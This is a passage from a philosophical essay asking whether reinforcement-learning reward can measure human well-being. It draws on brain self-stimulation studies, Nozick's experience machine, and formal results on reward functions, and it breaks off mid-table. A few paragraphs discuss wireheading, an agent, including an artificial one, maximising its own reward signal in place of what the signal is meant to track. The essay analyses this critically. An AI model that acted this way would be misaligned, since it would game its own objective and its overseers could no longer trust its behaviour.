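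Heathwood replies that nothing guarantees your informed self would wish you well. It might find your ignorance pathetic and want you to suffer. We could require it to be benevolent, but being benevolent means wanting what is good for you, which is what the theory is meant to explain. This is a serious objection to the claim that informed desires are what well-being *is*. It matters less if we only want to find out what is good for someone, because most people wouldn't turn against themselves just because they had learned more.

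### Why innate reward should have any authority

Even where reward gives better answers than desire, we can ask why it should determine what is good for a person. Natural selection gave people these rewards because they helped our ancestors to have descendants, and someone who does not want children might reasonably ask why that should matter to her own welfare.

The economist Lucie Letrouit thinks that innate rewards have become bad guides. In *The economics of innate rewards*, Letrouit (2023) argues that they were "natural allies" for hunter-gatherers and have turned into "natural deceivers". Sweetness used to lead people to fruit and now leads them to energy bars with far more sugar. Meanwhile asbestos and radioactivity are dangerous but produce no unpleasant signal, and buying something online takes almost no effort. She represents a person's choice as a weighted average:

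choice value = αβR + (1 − αβ)M

R is the innate reward from an action, and M is the action's value by the person's considered standards, which may include health, morality or religion. The weight α is the influence of habits learned from reward, which tends to rise when a person is hungry or stressed. This learning comes partly from innate reward and partly from the person's considered standards, and β is the share from innate reward.

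Suppose β is 0.5 and an energy bar has an innate reward of 10 and a considered value of −2 for a woman who is trying to eat less sugar. When she is calm, α is 0.2 and the bar's choice value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so she doesn't buy it. After a stressful day, α rises to 0.6 and the choice value becomes 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so she buys it. Letrouit would call the purchase inefficient, because it did not maximise what she considers valuable. Someone who measured welfare by innate reward would say that her mistake was not buying the bar when she was calm.

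This plausibly describes how people come to regret snacks, but it doesn't show that the pleasure of eating one is worthless. Letrouit *assumes* that innate rewards have no value beyond their role as signals. She also says she will not distinguish rewards from pleasures, and describes "experienced utility" as the pleasure and happiness a person really experiences. Yet in her model experienced utility depends only on M, so the pleasure of the bar adds nothing to it unless the woman's own standards give that pleasure some weight. A hedonist would reject that. Letrouit's complaint that innate rewards mislead people is also mainly about survival. Sex with contraception has no reproductive value, but it may still be good for people.

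The evolutionary origin of reward does not by itself discredit it as a measure of welfare. Natural selection also gave us the capacity to feel pain, and severe pain is bad for people whatever it evolved for. Desires come from genes, parents, advertising and luck, so a desire theorist who dismisses reward because of its origin will have trouble defending desire.

A more positive defence starts from the widely shared idea that what is good for a person must be able to motivate that person. It would be odd to tell someone that opera is good for her if she could never come to care about it. Innate rewards pass this test easily because they shape what people pursue from birth, whereas a person might not care at all about some items on an objective list. Sripada even calls the reward function an agent's "North Star". He imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. If it knows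 what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it cannot choose the grapes.

But being unable to escape an aim does not make it good for you. Even if the cheese slowly poisoned the agent, the agent would still choose it. Sripada uses the example to argue that such agents are not truly responsible for what they do, because they had no say in what their reward functions favour. If a person's good must be able to move them, then something that could never move Clara is probably not good for her. But cravings can move people too, and so can Mia, so being able to move Clara is not enough to make something good for her.

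People do not give all their innate rewards the same authority. A woman who learns that she likes sugar because it helped her ancestors survive may well decide to eat less of it. If she learns that her love for her daughter has a similar explanation, she is very unlikely to decide to love her less. Both responses seem reasonable, but both feelings have an innate basis, so innateness cannot explain the difference. The difference seems to depend on what she still cares about once she knows where her feelings came from, and that explanation is much closer to an informed-desire theory than to the reward account.

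## Brain stimulation, simulated lives and reward as evidence

If reward is an event in the brain, the highest-scoring life might contain almost nothing on the list of primary rewards. A surgeon could put an electrode where the reward signals arise and leave the current on. The patient would still need food to stay alive, but could do without company, sex and everything else on the list. Under the strong claim that well-being consists in reward, this could be the best possible life.

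De Font-Reaulx uses this case against the view that reward is simply the innate signal. If it were, he argues, the optimal life would be spent pressing a button to maximise the signal, which AI researchers call wireheading. Yet people regard milder versions, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as unhealthy, and can resist them when they stop to think.

### Where the signal comes from

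Barto includes other parts of the animal's own brain in the learning agent's "environment" and holds that all reward signals come from inside the animal. Outside events such as praise can trigger these signals, water triggers them when the animal is thirsty, and a memory can trigger them without any outside event. An electric current in the right part of the brain is another internal trigger. Since the learning part of the brain receives only the signal, it would learn from the current just as it learns from praise.

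Butlin concludes that, on Barto's view, brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life. This follows only if we count reward signals rather than the objects that normally trigger them, and Barto is explaining how animals learn, not assessing their welfare. Stimulation could produce the signals without the objects, but that doesn't show which of the two matters to welfare.

### Rats at the pedal

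Reward signals can occur without their usual objects. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a short burst of current through an electrode in its brain. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported that current worked as a reward in the septal area, near the front of the brain, and in other regions.

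*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the experiments that followed. Each time a rat stepped on a pedal, it received a weak current for up to half a second and nothing else. How often it pressed depended on where in the brain the electrode was.

| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Any, with the current off | 5 or fewer, after the first hour |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
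| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Part of the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |

One rat pressed a pedal for electrical brain stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then went on at the same rate. Olds also made rats cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to get the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to get a meal. This comparison may exaggerate how much they wanted the stimulation, because Olds also concluded that rewards tend to reduce sensitivity to pain.

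Another group of rats had to run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four. The rats were therefore not just repeating a movement that the last burst had set off.

Olds thought his results counted against the theory that reward is always the reduction of a drive. It is hard to see what need a rat could be relieving for 26 hours. A defender of the need-based model might compare the current to the sweet drink with no calories, which brings a reward for relief that never comes. Some rats behaved as if they had had enough. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access to the current for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access all day.

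These experiments show that a signal can control behaviour as strongly as food does, even when it comes with no food or company. The rats may not have enjoyed the signal, since animals can want things without liking them.

### What patients reported

People can describe what stimulation feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, let several patients control the current to electrodes in their own brains. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a 1963 experiment in which a 35-year-old man could activate electrodes in eight places with a lever and a button. The researchers kept changing which electrode each control activated. The article treats the experiment as a clear case of mind control.

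*Physical Control of the Mind*, by the physiologist José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator with a counter for seventeen weeks. He pressed the button connected to his septal area most often. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a good reason to press it whether or not he enjoyed it. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath similarly concluded from two patients that people may stimulate themselves very often for reasons other than pleasure.

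Heath's best-known patient, B-19, seems to have been happier with the stimulation. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality*, B-19 stimulated his own septal area 1,200 times in one three-hour session, on average once every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 times in other sessions. He protested whenever the researchers took the device away, and described feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) also report euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation.

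We should be cautious about these reports. B-19 had a history of suicidal depression and was in police custody when he agreed to take part. The researchers who recorded his feelings were trying to change his sexual orientation and wanted the stimulation to work. We can also learn little from sessions of a few hours about what years of stimulation would be like. Still, the case of the man with narcolepsy is a reason not to infer pleasure from pressing. His favourite button often left him frustrated, so a high number of presses would have been poor evidence that his day was going well.

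### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a device that lets scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you actually float in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you believe they are real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse. He argued that we want to do things as well as experience doing them, and that we want to be a certain sort of person, such as someone brave or kind, which a person in a tank is not. He added that we want contact with a reality that people did not create.

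A person in the machine experiences what seem to be friends and achievements. The electrode produces only the signal that friends and achievements might have caused, without the appearance of either. Someone could therefore object to one device and accept the other, as different versions of the reward account do.

| What counts towards the score | Electrode | Experience machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | High score | High score |
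| Appearances that normally trigger the signals, such as a friend's face | Almost nothing | High score |
| Real food, partners and company | Only the food that keeps the person alive | Only the food that keeps the person alive |

Butlin defines a reward function as a disposition to treat *stimuli* as valuable, which fits either of the last two rows, because a stimulus might be the friend or the familiar face as the brain registers it. The need-based model also rules out the electrode, because the current reduces no need. Whether it rules out the machine depends on whether simulated company would really relieve loneliness.

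The answer may also depend on what pleasure is. Butlin points out that if pleasure is itself what people find rewarding, any very pleasant life is high in reward, including one in the machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only one kind of reward among several, or if it is a signal that can occur without the reward. Butlin distrusts measures that favour simulated or stimulated lives because many philosophers judge that such lives would not be good.

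### What people say they would choose

That judgement is less secure than it looks. The online essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes a machine that gives you the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of a very long life, while a spacecraft carries you away from everyone else. It reports that most people turn this down. Readers replied that the word "machine" suggests something like a morphine pump, and that people are bad at predicting what they could resist, giving the example of friends who play *World of Warcraft*. One reader would accept a machine that simulated company, but still disliked the thought of actually being alone.

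The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested whether people refuse Nozick's experience machine because they value reality or because they don't want to give up the life they have. He reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine by mistake and could now leave or stay. About 87% chose to stay when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. A little under half chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, and half did when told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

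If people cared only about reality, nearly all of them should have left, and if they cared only about pleasant experience, they should have left for Monaco. De Brigard explains the results by people's attachment to the status quo, real or simulated. This fits the even split, but a student who leaves the machine loses everyone she has ever loved, or seemed to love, so her reluctance may come from love rather than a dislike of change. The prisoners' choice is also compatible with valuing reality, since people can think contact with reality is good for them without thinking it is worth a life in jail.

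Dan Weijers (2014) tried to eliminate the effect of the status quo on people's answers. In one of his cases, a stranger has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of the good times in the machine. Asked what would be best for the stranger, slightly more than half of the participants chose the machine, while only about one in six wanted to enter Nozick's original machine themselves. Weijers's question is more directly about welfare than Nozick's, because people may refuse to plug in out of duty to their families. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that many more people would take a pill that made their experiences more pleasant than would enter the machine. The pill leaves people among their real friends, so the difference suggests that contact with the world matters to many of them.

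Together, these studies make people's common refusal to enter the machine a weak argument against hedonism and against versions of the reward account that count appearances. They don't show that a simulated life is as good as a real one, because people were so divided. We also learn little from them about the electrode, which would not give its user even simulated friends.

### Whether a stimulated signal is a mistake

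A defender of the reward account could reply that the reward function assigns numbers to food and friends, not to electric currents. On this view, the signal from an electrode is an error, like the weight a bathroom scale shows when someone pushes its needle by hand.

The reply works less well against the experience machine. If a man steps on the scale holding a suitcase, it correctly measures the total load but overstates his own weight. Similarly, a brain in the machine responds to a friendly face as it always has. Whether this is an error depends on whether the reward function is about friendly faces or friends. Our ancestors nearly always met the two together, so their reward signals would have been the same either way. We could say that the function is about whatever natural selection built it to detect, presumably useful allies, but by that standard the rewards of sex with contraception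 might be errors too.

The mathematics does not give us a standard for calling a reward signal mistaken either. The states that an animal's reward function scores include what is happening inside its brain. If electrical stimulation of the brain produces a strong signal, we can write down a function that gives that state a large number, and the animal is then maximising its reward perfectly. We can call the signal mistaken only if there is something it is supposed to represent.

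### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx proposes a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, in response to a puzzle. Whatever plays the role of reward in people has to be simple enough for the brain to produce innately, since it drives learning, but it also has to be what people are ultimately trying to get. The standard theory uses one number for both purposes. But the innate signal is suited only to driving learning, and the goals people acquire are suited only to being what they ultimately pursue.

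His solution is to distinguish reward signals from basic value, which is what the mind tries to maximise. Reward signals drive learning by providing evidence of basic value. He compares this to seeing how far away something is. Light from a tree stimulates the retina, and the brain uses this to estimate the distance. The estimate is about the tree, not the retina. In the same way, cheese causes a reward signal, and the mouse's brain uses the signal to estimate how valuable the cheese is.

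On this view, an electrode's effect is like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its cause. Other information can also change the estimate. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of wanting a doughnut, then wanting it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, although its taste has not changed.

In the formal version, the reward function of the standard theory gives way to a function uθ(s, a, s′). This is the basic value of taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. It depends on θ (theta), a fixed parameter that the agent cannot observe. After each step, the agent receives an observation, o, such as a reward signal. How likely each observation is depends on θ:

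P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θ)

The agent assigns a probability to each possible value of θ, based on everything that has happened so far, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. A hypothesis gains support to the extent that it made the latest observation more likely than its rivals did. The agent's estimate of how good a situation is, V̂, is the average of the situation's value under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypothesis's probability.

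In an example with invented numbers, a woman at first thinks there is a 50% chance that an activity has a basic value of 10 and a 50% chance that it has none. She then gets a strong reward signal.

| Activity | Chance of a strong signal if it is valuable | Chance of a strong signal if it is worthless | Belief that it is valuable afterwards | Estimated value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a new food | 90% | 10% | 90% | 9 |
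| Pressing a button, not knowing about the electrode | 90% | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Pressing a button, knowing about the electrode | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5 |

Once she knows about the electrode, the signal is not evidence that pressing the button is valuable, because it would have occurred either way. Her estimate therefore stays at 5. Olds's rats knew nothing about electrodes, so the middle row describes their situation.

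The last row also shows that the theory alone gives her no reason to stop pressing. She has no reason to raise her estimate, but no reason to lower it either, and 5 may be more than she expects from dinner. To reject the button, she needs some other reason to think it worthless, and the obvious one is that pressing it only produces a signal or a pleasant feeling. But one hypothesis about θ is that pleasant feelings are what has basic value. If that is true and the current feels good, the electrode is an excellent way to get what she is after. De Font-Reaulx says that a rational agent of this kind, including an artificial one, would not wirehead, because it would be producing misleading evidence for itself. This holds only if the agent is trying to maximise something other than the signal or the feeling that comes with it.

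Uncertainty gives her a better reason to hold back. In online comments under the name paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx suggests that an agent unsure whether its reward signals are accurate would avoid irreversible choices, since it might later find out it had been wrong. So even if the woman was willing to try the button for an afternoon, she would have a reason not to have the current switched on for life.

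### When learning succeeds

An agent need not use Bayes' rule. The ordinary update from prediction errors also works, with the observation o in place of r:

δ = o + γV(s′) − V(s)

De Font-Reaulx gives a condition under which this leads to correct estimates. For any given step, the signal has to equal the step's basic value on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = uθ*(s, a, s′)

Here θ* is the true value of θ. Individual signals can be too high or too low, as long as the errors cancel out. If the agent also stores a separate value for every state, as the standard proof assumes, its estimates converge on the true values. The standard theory is the special case in which every signal is exactly right. The Bayesian agent requires a well-specified model and evidence that is not systematically misleading.

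He also gives a case in which learning fails. Suppose basic value depends on eating healthily, but the reward signal responds to sugar. The following example uses invented numbers for four helpings of each of two foods.

| What the person has | Basic value | Signals on four occasions | Average signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup | 2 | 1, 3, 0, 4 | 2 |
| Fizzy drink | −1 | 3, 2, 4, 3 | 3 |

The signals for the soup vary a lot, but an agent that adds a small fraction of δ to its estimate each time will end up close to 2. Its estimate for the drink will end up close to 3, and more experience will only make that estimate steadier. This is the same problem as the sweet drink in the need-based model, except that de Font-Reaulx can say the person is wrong about what they are aiming at.

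It is unclear how the person could discover the mistake. Health may matter and the signal may be biased towards sugar, or sugar may matter and the signal may be accurate. If both hypotheses predict the same signals, having more drinks won't help anyone choose between them. Reading the label on a doughnut helps only someone who already has a reason to think that calories count against it. That reason could come from other signals, such as feeling sick afterwards, but some unhealthy foods never produce such a warning. Without a warning, the person must have started with a built-in expectation about what basic value is like.

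### Whether the hidden quantity is well-being

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in motivation, as in the example of Kurt and holiness, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes the mind's estimates of it accurate. If basic value were well-being, the theory would support the weak claim that reward is a usable indicator of well-being. Reward signals would then be evidence of how well a person's life was going, and an electrode would merely corrupt that evidence.

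The comparison with sight fails here. A tree's distance from us doesn't depend on anyone looking at it, and we can check it with a tape measure. In the sugar case, health is the true target only because de Font-Reaulx stipulated it. For a real person, something else would have to determine θ*. If natural selection does, basic value is probably something like having descendants, and a happy couple who use contraception are misreading their evidence. If θ* is whatever the person would want after full reflection, the theory becomes a desire theory with an unusual account of how people learn. If θ* is whatever is good for the person, we need a theory of well-being before we can tell which signals are accurate.

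De Font-Reaulx, writing as paul dfr, argues that what people desire and what is desirable are different concepts, because otherwise we couldn't ask whether we want what is good. Basic value is what a mind aims at, so it belongs with what people desire, and his argument is a reason not to equate it with what is good. It remains an open question whether a mind that estimated basic value perfectly would lead its owner towards a good life.

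The theory improves on the idea that people love others as a means to reward. De Font-Reaulx holds that every motivational state tracks expected basic value. Clara's love for Mia would then reflect her mind's estimate of what life with Mia is worth, and the hours of reward would be part of the evidence for that estimate. But if life with the other girl had slightly more basic value, a mind that maximised basic value would still make the exchange.

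## Whether one number can describe how well a life goes

Reward and de Font-Reaulx's basic value are both single quantities, so every dinner, friendship and toothache counts as some amount of the same thing, and the amounts add up to a score for the whole life. Whether we can score lives this way depends partly on how brains work and partly on mathematics.

### A common scale in the brain

People regularly choose between things as different as a sandwich and a phone call, which suggests that their brains put both on a common scale. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher (2012) reviewed brain-imaging studies of such choices and argued that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex follows the value of many kinds of reward, including food and money, in a "common currency". Carruthers writes in *On Valence* that researchers increasingly think the currency behind all intuitive decisions is valence,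 the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling.

Hayden and Niv accept that the activity of many neurons varies with how much a subject values something in a particular task, but they consider the possibility that the brain doesn't represent value as amounts of a common currency at all. A brain can choose a sandwich over a phone call by ranking it higher, without representing that the sandwich is worth 1.4 phone calls. We would need that sort of information to add up how well a whole life goes.

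*Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* describes a rival theory, in which several decision-making systems each choose an action separately and compete for control. Nathaniel Daw and John O'Doherty, who have reviewed research on such systems, distinguish habits, which repeat actions that were rewarded before, from goal-directed choices, which depend on what the outcome is worth now.

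These systems may not use the same rewards. That might explain why Balleine's well-fed rats kept pressing a lever, whereas Mollenauer's slowed in the alley at once. The pressing may have depended on a stored value for food, and the running on a system that responds directly to hunger. Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that individual dopamine cells respond to prediction errors about different features of a reward, rather than all signalling one shared number.

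Suppose a biscuit gives a man a reward of 5 in one system, because it is sweet, and −1 in another, because he is already full. Adding up the rewards over his life then gives two totals, one for each system. To combine them into one number, we would need a rate for converting one system's rewards into the other's, and his brain might not contain one.

Sripada defends the common scale in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026). He distinguishes a currency people use to decide from one they use to learn, and a currency for comparing options from one at a higher level. His reply is reasonable, since something has to determine which system controls the body, but it need not measure how much a biscuit adds to a life. A scale for decisions would also measure V, what people expect from their options, while the return is the sum of the rewards, r.

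Sripada also distinguishes the claim that brains actually compute with a common value from the economist's claim that we can describe consistent choices as if brains did. The reward account depends on the first claim. The second is mathematical, and we can say exactly when it is true.

### What adding up requires

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out five conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. The paper starts with preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. If we read "history" as "life" and "preferred" as "better for the person", the five conditions become claims about welfare, and philosophers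 have disputed most of them.

| Condition | What it requires | A view of welfare that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lives, one is better or they are equally good | Some lives are incomparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Different goods decide different comparisons |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third outcome doesn't change which is better | Needs are limits to stay within, not amounts to maximise |
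| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No amount of a lower pleasure makes up for losing a higher one |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two lives multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor | What an event is worth depends on what came before it |

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that we can give each life a number, u, so that better lives get higher numbers and a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes. The fifth condition lets us break that number up into rewards:

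u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is one event, h is everything that happens after it, and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on the event. A life in which nothing happens scores 0. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward function exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions.

Bowling and colleagues do not claim that people's preferences meet the conditions for being represented by one number. Psychologists have shown many times that people choose inconsistently, but Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. Similarly, the values of different lives might be fully consistent even if nobody chose between those lives consistently.

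### Sticking with one thing

Some ordinary goals break the conditions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever of the four it chooses. A "Markov" reward function depends only on the agent's current situation, its action and where the action leads. No such function makes those four ways of behaving better than all the others.

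For example, a woman might practise medicine or music in her youth, and either one in middle age. Suppose a life devoted to either would be better for her than a life divided between them. Medicine gives a reward of *a* in youth and *c* in middle age, and music gives *b* and *d*.

| Youth | Middle age | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Medicine | a + c |
| Music | Music | b + d |
| Medicine | Music | a + d |
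| Music | Medicine | b + c |

The rewards in the two devoted lives add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards in the two divided lives. So the devoted lives cannot both score higher than both divided lives, whatever the four numbers are. An ordinary discount factor doesn't change this, because it only shrinks c and d.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such cases are. In small artificial environments, they repeatedly drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours and looked for a reward function that would favour each set. In nearly every environment, some sets had no such function, and these sets became more common as the behaviours within a set became more varied. People's goals are not random, so we can infer little about human lives from the exact proportions, but the woman's case is plausible.

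In another of their examples, two ways of behaving differ only in a situation the agent never reaches, so they always earn the same reward. Two women, for instance, might be equally loyal to their friends all their lives, although one would have betrayed hers for enough money, which nobody ever offered. Their lives would earn the same reward, which seems right as a measure of welfare unless virtue itself benefits the person who has it.

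Freedom is harder to capture in one number. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines "modal" tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. A wife who happily stays at home but could leave may spend her days exactly like one whose door is locked but who never tries it. Many people would think the first woman better off, even though both have the same food, sex and company.

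### Careers that are hard to rank

Philosophers have argued most about the completeness condition. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Suppose a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist both seem good for a man, and neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better. Yet it seems that even with the higher salary, the legal career still wouldn't be better than the musical one.

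Someone may judge that neither law nor another career would be better for them, and that a small pay rise in law wouldn't change this. A single number for each life can't represent that judgment. If neither career is better, both must have the same score, say 70, and the pay rise then makes law better by taking it to 71. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that such careers are comparable, but stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". Single numbers can't represent this relation either, because one number can only be greater than, smaller than or equal to another. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who expresses a goal as a reward has already ruled out incomparable outcomes.

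A defender of the reward account can reply that we are just unsure which career is better. If someone can't tell which of two heavy suitcases weighs more, adding a sock to one won't settle it, but both suitcases have exact weights. Careers may also have exact values that are hard to judge from the inside. This reply is good enough to keep Raz's argument from being decisive, but it can't show that there is a single scale of value because it assumes one.

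Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that people have such a scale even for everyday decisions. They use Chang's idea of a "covering value", the respect in which we compare two things. Their example is a university choosing between two candidates. One scores 62 on a measure of research and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and the other scores 40 and 7. The university can easily say who is better at each, but Walasek and Brown think there is no higher scale, such as "academic quality", on which to weigh a lead of 22 in research against 3 points in teaching.

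If people can only rank options on each value separately, their overall preferences may go round in circles. Suppose a woman compares three flats.

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Location | B | C | A |
| Size | C | A | B |

Flat A beats flat B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and location, and C beats A on location and size. If someone always takes the flat that wins on more values, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which breaks transitivity. Walasek and Brown connect this to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow and suggest that it helps explain the inconsistent choices psychologists observe.

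They concede that it is difficult to prove that no common scale exists, but argue that many puzzling findings would be less puzzling if none did. They set aside whether things like loving relationships are comparable. Their evidence is about how people choose, so it is a bigger problem for desire theories that rely on choices than for hedonism. A hedonist can say that welfare itself is the covering value, the value by which options are compared, and that pleasure measures it.

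### Several rewards at once

Perhaps a life should have several scores, one for each kind of reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that animals have several kinds of reward, because they pursue food, water, sex and social bonds as separate objectives. Even salt involves several signals, from its taste, the sensations of eating it and its concentration in the blood.

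Vamplew and colleagues argue that if we combine the scores by giving each a weight and adding them up, some good compromises can never get the highest total. Suppose a man can have 10 units of food and no company, 10 of company and no food beyond what keeps him alive, or 4 of each. If food has a weight of w and company 1 − w, the three options score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights gives the balanced life the highest score.

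This argument counts against weighted sums, but not against using one number. If the man starts with a deficit of 10 in each need and we measure his remaining drive by straight-line distance, the balanced life leaves him with less drive (√(36 + 36), or about 8.5) than each of the others (10). Hamidi and Deacon agree that having several drives does not by itself rule out a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues also say that pain and hunger can't share one signal because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours. That isn't convincing either, since a single function can give pain a large negative number now and hunger a small one that grows.

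Strict priorities are a more serious problem. If no amount of lemonade makes up for losing *Pride and Prejudice*, as Crisp's reader claims, continuity fails. Someone who gives the novel strict priority has to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of having it, with only tap water otherwise, to a guaranteed lifetime of excellent lemonade without it. Continuity allows the lemonade to be better than this gamble, but strict priority requires choosing the gamble however small the chance, which is hard to accept.

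Hamidi and Deacon think independence also fails, because staying within the body's limits matters more than how much a person gets. For example, a man might want as much food as possible while keeping his risk of death at or below 1%.

| Plan | Average food | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | 4 | 0% |
| Hunt | 10 | 2% |
| Toss a coin: gather or rest | 2 | 0% |
| Toss a coin: hunt or rest | 5 | 1% |

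He prefers gathering to hunting, because hunting breaks his limit. But he prefers a coin toss between hunting and rest to one between gathering and rest, although both tosses give him the same chance of rest. No reward function produces this pattern. Still, the pattern concerns how to take risks. By the evening the man has eaten a certain amount and is either alive or dead, and his rule gives us no reason to doubt that a single number can describe how his day went.

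### Rising and falling lives

The last condition concerns time. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman compares two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and improves, ending in success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts very well and gets steadily worse. Even if the good and bad times add up to the same total in both lives, Velleman thinks most people would judge the improving life better.

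A sum of rewards with an ordinary discount factor can never agree. Suppose a good year gives g and a bad year gives b. The rising life totals b + γg and the falling life totals g + γb, so the rising life is ahead by

(b + γg) − (g + γb) = −(g − b)(1 − γ)

This is zero without discounting and negative with it. At best the two lives tie.

One reply is that we haven't imagined equal sums, because a man whose life has gone downhill remembers better days and misses them, which makes his later years worse than we supposed. Another is to add a reward for improvement, equal to half the change since the previous period. A life of 2, 4, 6 and 8 then gains 3 points and totals 23, while a life of 8, 6, 4 and 2 loses 3 and totals 17. Such a reward could well be innate, since it requires only a memory of the last period, and Gershman cites evidence that people like rising payments.

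But a bonus for improvement doesn't cover an example from Velleman. A couple quarrel for ten years, learn from it and become happy together. In another version, they divorce after ten years and one of them is immediately just as happy with someone new. Both lives have the same levels of happiness in the same order, so they get the same bonus. Velleman thinks the first life may be better, because the bad years helped bring about the later happiness. To score the first life higher, a reward function would have to respond to how the later happiness came about.

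### Letting the whole past count

The usual repair is to let each reward depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four conditions are then enough. We define the reward for an event t after a history h as the amount by which it raises the value of the life:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When we add these up, everything cancels except the value of the whole life. We can now handle the woman who might practise medicine or music. Suppose a devoted life is worth 10, a divided one 6 and either kind of youth 5. Practising medicine in middle age then gives a reward of 5 after a youth in medicine and 1 after a youth in music. The same method works for Velleman's couple.

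A reward function that takes a person's past into account can represent nearly any view of how well a life goes, which is a weakness. We had to decide that a devoted life was worth 10 before we could calculate any rewards, so the rewards can't be our reason for valuing it at 10. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective list theorist could each write down such a function, as long as they ranked lives consistently. The function also no longer depends only on food, sex and company, since the same dinner with the same friends may be worth 5 to one person and 1 to another because of what they did thirty years earlier.

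People could hardly learn from such a function either. Bowling and colleagues point out that it generally requires a complete memory of the past. In an Alignment Forum post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley discuss an agent that has to maximise one thing while reaching a threshold on another. The agent might reach the threshold and later fall below it, so its reward can't be calculated until the end and is zero at every step before that. If a person's reward worked this way, it would come only at the end of life, so a baby could not use it to learn to value milk.

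A smaller, more promising repair is to add a few facts about the past to the agent's current state, as Barto did with hunger. An innate function might respond to whether someone is familiar, or whether the agent has practised a task. This would cover some of the cases above, but each addition needs its own evidence that human brains work that way.

### The same choices from different totals

Suppose that rewards do add up. We would still need to know how large they are, and the obvious way to find out is to watch what people do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this leaves a great deal open. Give every state s any number you like, Φ(s), and each time the agent moves from s to s′, add to its reward

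F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an endless life, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

as long as the numbers Φ stay within some limit. Each later term cancels, so the total changes by an amount that depends only on where the agent started. Whatever was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, this is the only kind of change that is safe in every environment.

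The change can reverse a comparison between two people. When reward was the fall in drive, Anna, who waited ten steps for relief from a drive of 10, did better than Ben, who never needed anything. If Φ is the drive itself and γ = 0.9, adding F turns the reward into −0.1 times the drive that remains after each step, so Ben now does better.

| Person | Total when reward is the fall in drive | Total when reward is −0.1 × drive |
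|---|---|---|
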